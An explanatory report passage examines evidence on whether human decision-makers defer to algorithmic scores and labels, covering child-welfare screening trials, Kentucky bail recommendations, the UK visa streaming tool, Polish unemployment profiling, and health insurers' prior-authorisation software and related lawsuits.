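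During the tool's first 17 months, a fault made some scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero when a family did have a record, so the software calculated the score as if the recorded events had never happened. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

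The fault allowed a comparison that no agency could ethically have set up on purpose. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Workers who simply followed the screen would have treated the two groups alike. They also investigated 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake.

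The investigators' findings supported the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers could catch these errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave no explanation for its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether one would have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, making the same error of omission as the nurse in the MRI example.

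The tool still changed which families workers investigated. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The 57% figure shows that workers resisted a false label more than a correct one, but it is also less reassuring than it looks, because we don't know how many of these families they would have investigated if the screen had been right. Many of the families probably had true scores just below the cut-off. If workers would have investigated 50% of all these families without the false label, the label led to seven extra investigations per 100 families.

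Workers investigated roughly the same share of families who should have had the mandatory label whatever score the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made so little difference, it is unclear why investigations of these families rose from 58% to 71%. The tool's arrival may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores for a difference to be visible.

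### Random access to a score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county by randomizing which households' scores staff could see. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

In this county, teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. Someone reads out what the caller said, and then a team member, usually the supervisor, looks up the score. The software calculates the score mainly from the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't use the new report. The screen showed no score for households in the control group. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes at least 73% of the time when one was available.

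If the teams had deferred to the score, they would have investigated more of the high-scoring children and fewer of the low-scoring ones. They did neither. They investigated about 30% of reports, and that share barely varied with the score, whether or not they could see it. (An earlier draft reported that seeing the score made teams slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills withdrew this finding after realising that it came from including 544 children whose teams had not consulted the tool.)

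Even so, children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped, even though nobody followed it, by changing what the teams talked about. When a score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The software had already summed up the family's history, which may have left more time to ask what had changed. Asking this matters because a high score doesn't always mean another visit would be useful. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year.

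Other results fit this account. Children the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score, which suggests that teams with scores were better at recognising who was safe. When teams did send an investigator, they found an injury in about 11% of cases with scores, compared with 6% without. The benefits were almost all in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills also estimate that requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would probably have given worse results than letting the teams decide.

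The evidence of better health is only suggestive. The fall in injuries could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.068), and the result for the index only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. Any score, whatever its value, might have worked as a reminder to think about family history.

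A second randomised trial, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found a different pattern in 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score moved towards it, placing more of the highest-risk children in foster care and giving them more services. Little changed for other children. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, which suggests that the supervisors were right to move towards the score, although some of the drop may be because children in foster care are no longer at home.

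The two trials and the Allegheny fault all suggest that people don't simply follow the scores they see. The Colorado result poses the biggest problem for detecting deference from records, because an auditor who compared the teams' decisions with the scores would have concluded that the teams ignored the tool, although it had apparently changed which children they chose to investigate.

Several features of the Colorado process may have protected the teams' judgement. They heard the case before they saw the score, discussed it as a group and didn't need permission to disagree with the software. The score also wasn't a direct recommendation on the decision they had to make. A team given a removal risk of 14% still has to decide whether to send someone round this week, whereas an insurance reviewer shown "likely not met" can simply copy it as the decision.

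### Separating a recommendation from the risk behind it

Kentucky's bail system can be used to measure the effect of a risk label on its own. After an arrest, a court employee interviews the defendant and fills in a checklist that scores the defendant from 0 to 24 points. Within 24 hours, the employee phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to be released. The judge hears the risk level but not the points. Up to 5 points is low risk, 6 to 13 is moderate, and 14 or more is high.

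In June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, with no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Because the checklist and its scoring stayed the same, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction that judges could already use. The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

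Defendants with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky, so if judges treat them very differently, the extra point of risk can't be the main reason. Comparing all defendants who got the recommendation with all those who didn't wouldn't show the recommendation's effect, because the first group posed less risk and judges would have treated them more leniently anyway.

After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Besides getting a different recommendation, the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the line, and those defendants were less likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap between the two groups in avoiding money bail.

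| Period | What differed at the line | Gap in release without money bail |
|---|---|---|
| After the law | Recommendation, risk level, felony records | 12.7 points |
| Before the law | Risk level, felony records | 6.5 points |
| Difference | Recommendation | 6.2 points |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. Albright checked this by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law, only 2 points more than before, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation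 itself accounts for an increase of 30% to 40%.

The most telling result concerns people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the recommendation added no information, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Double counting and anchoring, discussed earlier, don't explain this well, because they concern how people estimate a probability, and judges had little reason to change their estimates here.

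Albright suggests that the recommendation changed who would get the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but a judge who followed a recommendation can cite it in defense. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and other explanations also fit the data. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have been respecting the law rather than the software. Judges also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and even a small effort can discourage disagreement, as it did in the experiment with emissions figures.

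For an insurer, the reason a label influences reviewers matters as much as the size of the effect. Hiding the label until after a first decision might help a reviewer who misjudges the evidence because of it. But a reviewer who follows the label to protect themselves would still want to see it, and would probably change the decision once it appeared.

Even so, Kentucky's judges demanded money bail in roughly half of the low- and moderate-risk cases, where the law recommended against it. Release without money bail in these cases had risen by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on the number of people in jail, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is consistent with Albright's result, since some people can pay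 money bail and go home. The Kentucky figures show that officials can reject a recommendation about half the time and still be strongly influenced by it.

The main limitation of the comparison at the cut-off is that it describes only defendants near 14 points. This matters less here than usual because Albright's broader comparison over time found increases of 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. An auditor could make a similar comparison wherever software turns a score into a label at a fixed cut-off.

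### Green, amber and red visa applications

The UK Home Office began using what it called a streaming tool for visa applications in 2015. The tool rated each application green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high), based on facts about the applicant, including nationality, and data on past immigration abuses. An officer then decided whether to issue the visa. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, gives figures for visit visas at the Croydon office.

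| Colour | Decisions expected per officer per day | Applications, January and February 2017 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

In a working day of just over seven hours, those targets allow about 6 minutes for a green application, 13 for an amber one and 18 for a red one. Officers were supposed to make extra checks on amber and red applications, such as verifying documents or phoning an employer. The software therefore set the depth of review before anyone had opened the file.

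The colour also determined which decisions needed a manager's approval. Officers had to get it before issuing a visa to a red applicant and, in general, before refusing a green one. Managers didn't have to check decisions that matched the colour, except as part of occasional sampling. In those two months, Croydon's officers went against the colour more than 3,600 times, which meant about 18 approvals per working day for each of the office's five managers. This left them little time to look at anything else, and the managers said they hadn't been able to do any sampling.

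Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for green applications. The concern was confirmation bias, in which an officer looks for evidence that supports the colour and overlooks evidence against it. The Home Office strongly disputed this.

The refusal rates alone can't show whether the ratings swayed officers, because applicants rated red may really have been much less likely to qualify. Officers still issued visas to nearly half of them. On applications to settle in Britain, officers approved a larger share of reds (72%) than of ambers (63%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply followed the ratings.

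Refusals are also an unreliable test of the tool's accuracy, because closer checks can lead to more of them. Suppose one in ten applicants of every colour exaggerates their salary, and officers can discover this only by phoning the employer. If officers phone only for red applications, they will refuse more of them, and the colour will look more accurate than it is. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, made a related argument when it took the Home Office to court. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI said the tool created a feedback loop, in which a nationality's high refusal rate helped to justify keeping it on a list of suspect nationalities.

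The inspectors' reading of individual files is more informative than the totals. Of 40 Croydon files in which officers had issued a family visit visa, 25 had incomplete or generic notes. Thirteen contained almost the same paragraph, which included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low" and nothing about the applicant's circumstances. In one amber case the officer had recorded that extra checks were complete, but the Home Office later admitted that nobody had made any. Managers told inspectors that the colour was only an indicator of risk, but appeared to use it to justify certain decisions when inspectors disputed them.

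A generic note doesn't prove that the officer failed to read the application. Officers had little time, and staff said they had local instructions to use the template. But the false record of extra checks shows that reviewers' notes can be an unreliable measure of how thoroughly they reviewed a case.

A later inspection, reported in Bolt (2020), *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, had more mixed findings. For visitors from Africa, officers were issuing visas to 99.5% of green applicants and 55% of red ones. Inspectors watched officers at work and were confident that the officers didn't refuse red applications automatically, but were less sure that they considered every green application on its merits. Home Office guidance said that green cases "should normally fall to be issued", and that few would end in refusal if the tool was working properly.

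That guidance treated agreement between officers and the tool as evidence that the tool was accurate. But officers would also have agreed with the tool if they approved green applications without much thought. Disagreement could mean that the officers were too lenient or that the tool was poorly calibrated. An internal review in 2018 found that officers had approved 65% of red applications from India, and concluded that the criteria for streaming "could be tighter".

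Approving applicants rated green too readily does not harm them. The system was more dangerous for the others, because applicants rated red faced more checks and officers needed permission to approve them. An insurer creates the same arrangement if it requires a supervisor's signature to approve a request labelled "likely not met" but not to deny it.

The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before a court had ruled on the challenge by JCWI and the digital rights group Foxglove. It said it did not accept the allegations, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). In a letter to the two groups, quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020), it promised a redesign by the end of October. By the time the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration inspected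 visit visa operations in December 2022 and January 2023, the department was using a replacement called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (*An inspection of visit visa operations*). The new name refers to how complex an application is rather than how risky the applicant is, though officers could still read a "complex" label as a bad sign.

A separate Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), helps officials choose what to do about people already in the country. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, that IPIC uses rules to include or exclude records and recommend which immigration action an official might consider next. It said this saves staff from searching for cases. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes IPIC as a tool that recommends migrants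 for particular decisions or enforcement action. The group spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received any details. Privacy International (2025) later complained to the regulator about rules covering areas including preparation for removal, failed applications to the scheme for EU citizens, and the conditions of immigration bail.

IPIC resembles a pre-sorted queue more than a sorting label, because it mainly affects whose file an official opens. Even if officials judged each file impartially, the tool would still determine who came under scrutiny. Publishing the rules would show whom IPIC selects, but measuring its influence on officials would also require data on what they do with its recommendations, and ideally on similar people it didn't select.

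### Unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 Poland's employment offices began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their answers to standard questions. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third could get very little. A clerk could change the profile if it seemed wrong. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported from government figures that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. Poland abolished the profiles in 2019.

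Human oversight may have been a formality, but this figure doesn't prove it, although people often cite it as proof. Like any agreement rate, it doesn't measure how often the clerks would have chosen a different profile on their own. If they would have done so in 10% of cases, nearly all of that disagreement disappeared once the computer had given its answer, but if they would have done so in only 0.6%, the computer had almost no influence.

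Clerks could also disagree with the software without overriding it. They asked the questions, so a clerk who wanted a different result could have interpreted an ambiguous answer more generously so that the software produced that result. The records would then show the clerk agreeing with the software. If this happened often, the override rate would understate how much discretion clerks used.

Still, 0.58% is suspiciously low. Judging how hard it will be for someone to find work is subjective, and two clerks who interviewed the same person separately would surely disagree more often than once in 170 cases. Some deference is therefore likely, though we can't tell from this whether the clerks were too lazy to disagree, too busy, afraid of their managers, or convinced that the profiles were fair. An employment office could have tested for deference without much effort by asking clerks to choose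 a profile for a few hundred people before the software did.

### How the designs compare

The five kinds of evidence answer different questions, and a design that is good for one can be almost useless for another.

| Design | What it compares | What it is best at detecting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (Allegheny) | Cases with the same displayed score but different correct scores | Whether staff notice the machine's errors | The fault didn't affect families at random |
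| Random access (Colorado, Northampton) | Similar cases with and without a score | Whether access changes decisions or outcomes | Needs thousands of cases, and averages can hide opposite effects |
| Threshold (Kentucky) | Nearly identical cases on either side of a cut-off | The effect of the label, apart from the risk | Applies mainly to cases near the cut-off |
| Inspection (UK visas) | Files and working practices against the rules | How staff use the label and which checks they skip | Has no unlabelled cases to compare |
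| Override count (Poland) | Final decisions with the machine's answers | Whether staff ever disagree | Doesn't show what they would have decided alone |

Random assignment is the most trustworthy way to tell whether a score makes a difference, but it could easily miss a dangerous kind of deference. If the software makes a serious error in one case in 200 and staff follow it every time, the effect on the average outcome will be too small to detect. A fault like Allegheny's lets researchers study those cases directly, but the errors may be unusually easy or hard to catch. Allegheny's software had misread records that workers could check for themselves, so its errors were easier to catch than those of a model that is wrong for reasons nobody can see.

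Raw override rates are easy to collect but are an unreliable guide to how much software influences decisions. Allegheny's workers rejected about a third of mandatory labels, and Kentucky's judges rejected about half of the recommendations to release without money bail, yet decisions in both places had shifted substantially towards what the software indicated. The Colorado teams' decisions bore almost no relation to the scores, but seeing the scores apparently made a difference.

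The inspection provides the weakest evidence of cause and effect, but it found that a file recorded checks nobody had made and that managers defended disputed decisions by citing the colour. The statistical studies could not have revealed either of these things.

All the stronger results also come from the first years of a tool's use. The Kentucky data end two years after the recommendations began, the Allegheny data end 17 months after launch, and the Colorado trial lasted 17 months. Most of the officials had learned to make these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who start after a tool is introduced will be as good at noticing its mistakes. Allegheny's tool was still in use in 2024, so by then the county could have had call workers who had never done the job without it.

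## What insurers' documents and lawsuits show

There is no known equivalent of the Colorado trial for health insurance. The closest evidence comes from internal documents, news reports and lawsuits about a few large companies. These sources show what some of the companies built and what their managers wanted, but rarely what reviewers were thinking.

These cases involve three different problems, though people often treat them as one story about AI denying care. A reviewer may read the file but give the software's answer too much weight, which is automation bias. A manager may set a target that rewards agreeing with the software, so reviewers go along with it even when they think it is wrong. Or a person may sign a denial without opening the file. Hiding the software's answer might reduce automation bias, but it would do little about managers' targets and nothing about unread files.

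### UnitedHealthcare's sorting model

The fullest account is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It focuses on post-acute care, which is the nursing, rehabilitation and long-term hospital care that some patients need after an illness or injury.

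In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee heard about a model that sorted requested procedures into those it "auto approved" and those it "force pended", or set aside for a review team. The model took into account how often the company currently denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much money an automatic approval would save in reviewers' time. Services that reviewers had often denied were therefore presumably more likely to be sent to them again, which could create the kind of feedback loop that campaigners saw in the UK visa tool.

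The committee's April minutes record that early testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and that the increase was "validated based on finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". The Senate subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials, but made more of them when using the technology.

The first reviewers may have overlooked good reasons to deny some requests, which the new process helped them find. A less favourable explanation is that reviewers looked for something wrong with a request because they knew the software had declined to approve it. The file of an elderly patient recovering from a stroke may run to dozens of pages, and a reviewer who searches it for a reason to refuse will often find one.

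The minutes describe more denials, each with some evidence behind it. That result fits both readings, so the validation doesn't show which is right. The quoted passage also mentions only missed evidence against coverage. Reviewers can miss evidence in the patient's favour too, like the note on page 31 about the weak leg, and a fair test would have covered both. UnitedHealthcare could have given the same files to physicians who didn't know how the model had sorted them. If those physicians had denied just as many requests, the favourable reading would be much more convincing.

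Some of the increase in the denial rate could also come from which requests were counted. Automatic approvals take good requests out of the reviewers' pile, so reviewers can deny a larger share of what remains without denying more requests. It is unclear from the quoted minutes whether the rate covered all requests or only those that people reviewed. But the remark about missed evidence suggests that at least some decisions did change.

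In May the committee discussed the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage division, then tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to move some rules "from auto decision to force pend". The Senate subcommittee notes that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022. But the documents it quotes don't show that the model handled those requests, so the timing is weak evidence that the model caused the rise.

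### A tool that points to the evidence

At its April meeting, the same committee approved another tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which directs the reviewer to important evidence in the file. According to the minutes, the tool was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". In internal testing, it cut review time by six to ten minutes per request.

Committee members asked whether the software could introduce bias, and were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify that "the primary evidence is acceptable". That protects against errors of commission, since a reviewer who checks the highlighted passage may notice that the software has misread it. It protects much less against errors of omission, such as the nurse missing the note about the weak leg.

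Saving this time could be harmless, since reviewers learn little from the minutes they spend hunting for the right page in a long fax. But a reviewer who pages through the whole file may also notice something nobody told them to look for. With the tool, the 12-minute review in the earlier invented example would shrink to between two and six minutes. The subcommittee's report doesn't say how long UnitedHealthcare's reviews took before the tool, so we can't tell how much reading remained.

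CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, also developed tools to speed up or automate prior authorisation. It told the Senate subcommittee that these tools could not issue final denials. The people who issued final denials could see the tools' recommendations in the file, but CVS said they were "not directed to review those notes" or to base their decisions on them.

This is only slightly reassuring. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial weren't required to follow ChatGPT's recommendations either, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. On the other hand, reviewers may not read the notes they can see. If CVS's systems record who opens which part of a file, the company could compare the decisions of reviewers who saw a recommendation with those of reviewers who didn't. The comparison would be imperfect, because reviewers might consult the notes mainly for hard cases.

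### How nH Predict estimates a patient's stay

naviHealth manages post-acute care for several insurers, and a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, bought it in May 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. Among other things, it estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation.

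The Senate subcommittee obtained a document about a patient who entered such a facility in June 2019, before the purchase. nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

A projection of this kind estimates how long similar patients stay, not how long this patient needs care. If 16.6 days is typical for similar patients, perhaps half of them need longer. Under Medicare's rules, coverage depends on whether this particular patient still needs skilled care every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only in a skilled nursing facility. A forecast that is accurate for the group could therefore still be a poor guide to when one person's coverage should end.

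In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected length. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If managers applied the target to a whole caseload, an employee could let one patient stay another week but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

This would be pressure from management, and it could influence even someone who didn't trust the software. It would also make the software seem more accurate than it is. If staff steer patients towards leaving on the projected day, the records will match the projections, and a model trained on those records will make similar projections.

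UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour like that between the nurse and physician in the MRI example. Care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve more days in a facility but cannot refuse them. They refer doubtful cases to physicians called medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continued stays and about 122 medical directors.

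According to the memorandum, coordinators use the projections to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home. The projections also help them set the date of the next coverage review, although the final choice depends on their clinical judgement.

If the projection influences the review date, a denial on day 17 is unsurprising even if the physician never saw the projection and judged the case independently. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage then, while a similar patient reviewed on day 24 keeps it for at least another week. The software would have affected how long coverage lasted without affecting anyone's judgement. The attorney's example is therefore consistent with a physician who followed the projection, a physician who judged independently, or a coordinator who was trying to meet a target. To separate these explanations, researchers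 could compare reviews on the projected day with reviews of similar patients on other days. If reviews on the projected day ended in denial more often, the review date alone couldn't explain the difference.

The company's statements about admission to a facility are harder to follow than those about length of stay. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the software decided admissions. But UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any aspect of prior authorisation since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then. They may have used it only to plan a patient's care, but it could still have influenced which requests they approved and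 which they sent to a physician.

The accounts also differ on when naviHealth became involved. The subcommittee says naviHealth took over UnitedHealthcare's post-acute care in 2021 and links this to a sharp rise in denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. The company says naviHealth began providing some of these services in July 2019. Both could be right if naviHealth took on different tasks at different times, but any before-and-after comparison depends on the date. The rise is also poor evidence about projected lengths of stay, because the insurer denied these patients admission.

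### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*), alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

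That question differs from whether reviewers showed automation bias. A physician who opens the file, sees the projection and gives it far too much weight has still made the decision, so the company might win even if its reviewers were heavily biased. The plaintiffs might also win without proving that any particular denial was wrong. One of their theories, set out in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), is that members paid too much for insurance that didn't include the promised kind of review.

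The case may still produce better evidence than anyone outside the company has had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers meant it to do and whether they designed it "to supplant physician decision-making". The company must also produce records going back to November 2017 about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. Those records could confirm or refute STAT's account of the targets. The company doesn't have to disclose the software's source code or data.

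UnitedHealth must also identify the coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Lawyers could then question people who used the projections, although an employee biased by a projection may sincerely believe it made no difference.

The court has not yet ruled on the central dispute, which is whether nH Predict decides coverage. In August 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the judge had not decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone affected, a step called class certification. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose their expert evidence on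 class certification. In a parallel suit against Humana, which has had a contract with naviHealth since 2017, the *Scheduling Order* (2025) allows arguments on class certification to continue until 22 December 2026.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to online posts that presented the lawsuit as breaking news about an AI with a "90% error rate". That figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim about how often denials are overturned on appeal. It doesn't measure how many of nH Predict's projections were wrong, and it excludes the many patients who never appealed.

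### Batch denials at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system uses much simpler software. When a doctor bills for a test, the system checks whether Cigna covers that test for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the claim goes to a Cigna physician, who can reject it.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's physicians had signed claim denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours if the physicians read each file for two minutes.

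The average review time is too short for the physicians to have read more than a small fraction of the files, though a physician might have studied one claim in a batch and then signed the rest. Calling this automation bias would suggest that the physicians weighed the software's answer against the evidence and gave it too much weight, but they can hardly have looked at the evidence for most of these claims. Training them to be more sceptical or hiding the software's answer would not help, because the process gave them nothing else to go on.

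Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and speeds up payment to doctors. It also said the system doesn't deny anyone care, because the check takes place after the patient has had the test. But the patient may still have to pay for the test.

There is also a reasonable argument for such quick decisions. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, and the diagnosis on the claim is complete, a physician who reads the file will reach the same answer as the software. Quick decisions are risky when the code leaves something out. A bill for the MRI scan might say only "low back pain", while the fact that qualifies the patient is on page 31 of the file, where checking codes would not reveal it. Even if only 2% of 300,000 rejected claims were like this, 6,000 patients would have lost coverage they were entitled to.

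The lawsuit over PxDx, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023. The plaintiffs say that state law required Cigna to examine each claim individually. The judge ruled partly for Cigna, accepting that three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge allowed the rest of the case to proceed.

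Patients usually learn that an insurer has refused to pay, but not which process led to the refusal. This makes it hard for them to challenge a tool in court, and makes their complaints a poor guide to how often the tool is responsible for refusals.

Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) by the two sides. They had also agreed to question Cigna's witnesses jointly with the lawyers in a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut.

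### Choosing how many requests people review

eviCore, the review company mentioned earlier, belongs to Cigna's parent company. In 2024 ProPublica reported that eviCore's software estimates how likely a request is to win approval and approves it automatically if the estimate is high enough. eviCore can raise or lower that threshold, and some insiders called it "the dial". Raising it sends more requests to human reviewers and can therefore increase denials, as the earlier example of the pending threshold showed. The company's position is that its software doesn't deny requests and that clinicians make those decisions.

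Both accounts can be true. eviCore has to set the threshold somewhere, and a company might raise it because the software has been approving requests that fail the criteria. The reason for the change matters, as does what happens to the requests that the software no longer approves. There is limited evidence from one large customer, CVS, which sends eviCore more than 60% of its prior authorisation requests. The Senate subcommittee says that denial rates for those services stayed stable from 2019 to 2022, though the number of requests grew considerably. The average could have stayed stable even if eviCore had raised the threshold for a few expensive services.

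CVS's documents show how an insurer might choose such a threshold. In 2019, CVS tested a model that predicted whether it would approve a hospital or post-acute admission. The company tried two settings on requests from Medicare Advantage members.

| Setting | Rate of "mistake" approvals | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximize savings" | 1.5% | Gain of about $3.6 million |
| "Maximize auto-approvals" | 2.1% | Loss of more than $400,000 |

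A "mistake" was an automatic approval of a request that CVS's staff thought they should deny. According to the subcommittee's description, the calculation weighed the cost of these approvals against the savings in reviewers' time. It gave no value to sparing patients a delay or a wrongful denial, so it would tend to favour more human review than a calculation that included those benefits. CVS said it didn't use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. It also said it kept looking for ways to approve more requests automatically.

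Other CVS estimates, from October 2022, suggest how strong the financial case for human review can be. The company expected to save up to $13.3 million by automating as many as 174,000 reviews of hospital admissions, or about $76 each. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. An insurer that considered only those two averages would pay a person to review any request with more than about a 0.7% chance of ending in denial. (The 2019 test implies a smaller loss from each mistaken approval, around $2,700, which would put the break-even point nearer 3%.)

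With a threshold like that, many of the requests that reach a reviewer would very likely deserve approval. A reviewer would be seriously mistaken to assume that something must be wrong with a request because the software hadn't approved it. The software might have held it back only because its confidence score was 96% instead of 99%.

### Pressure that needs no software

Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very ill patients for extended periods, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The Senate subcommittee reported that it had so far found no evidence that predictive software was behind the rise, and pointed instead to two training sessions in late 2021, each with more than 100 reviewers. In both, the correct answer to the sample case was to deny the request, and one presentation stressed that these hospitals are a "high cost intervention".

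The 54% increase is less striking given that Humana had relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic, and the 2022 rate was only 7% higher than in 2019. The sessions may also have taught reviewers to apply the criteria correctly. Still, Humana's example is a reason to be careful about attributing an increase in denials to a new tool, because training, staffing, targets and rules can all change at the same time as the software.

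In an earlier Humana session, in June 2020, seven reviewers considered the same request for a long-term acute care hospital. Four voted to deny it and three voted to approve it. A label on the screen or a remark from a manager could easily change the outcome of a case this close.

CVS managers expected certain prior authorisation requests from Medicare Advantage members to grow by 16% in 2019 while the team that reviewed them shrank from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each person would have had about 28% more requests to review. Automation may well have offset the increase, but removing the easiest requests would have left reviewers with a harder mix.

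In January 2022 a senior CVS employee proposed a goal for how often requests were sent up to a physician. The employee's boss replied, implying that they could judge their success in avoiding "unnecessary" referrals by how often physicians denied the requests they received. A higher denial rate can mean that nurses are approving more of the good requests themselves, but it can also mean that physicians are denying requests they would once have approved. A physician who knows about the measure has a reason to agree with a "likely not met" label, whether or not it is accurate.

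### What selected documents can establish

Minutes and emails are good evidence of what people at a company said and planned, particularly because most of the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. They are weaker evidence that what people said was true. UnitedHealthcare's minutes show that someone told a committee the extra denials were valid, but not that an independent physician would have agreed.

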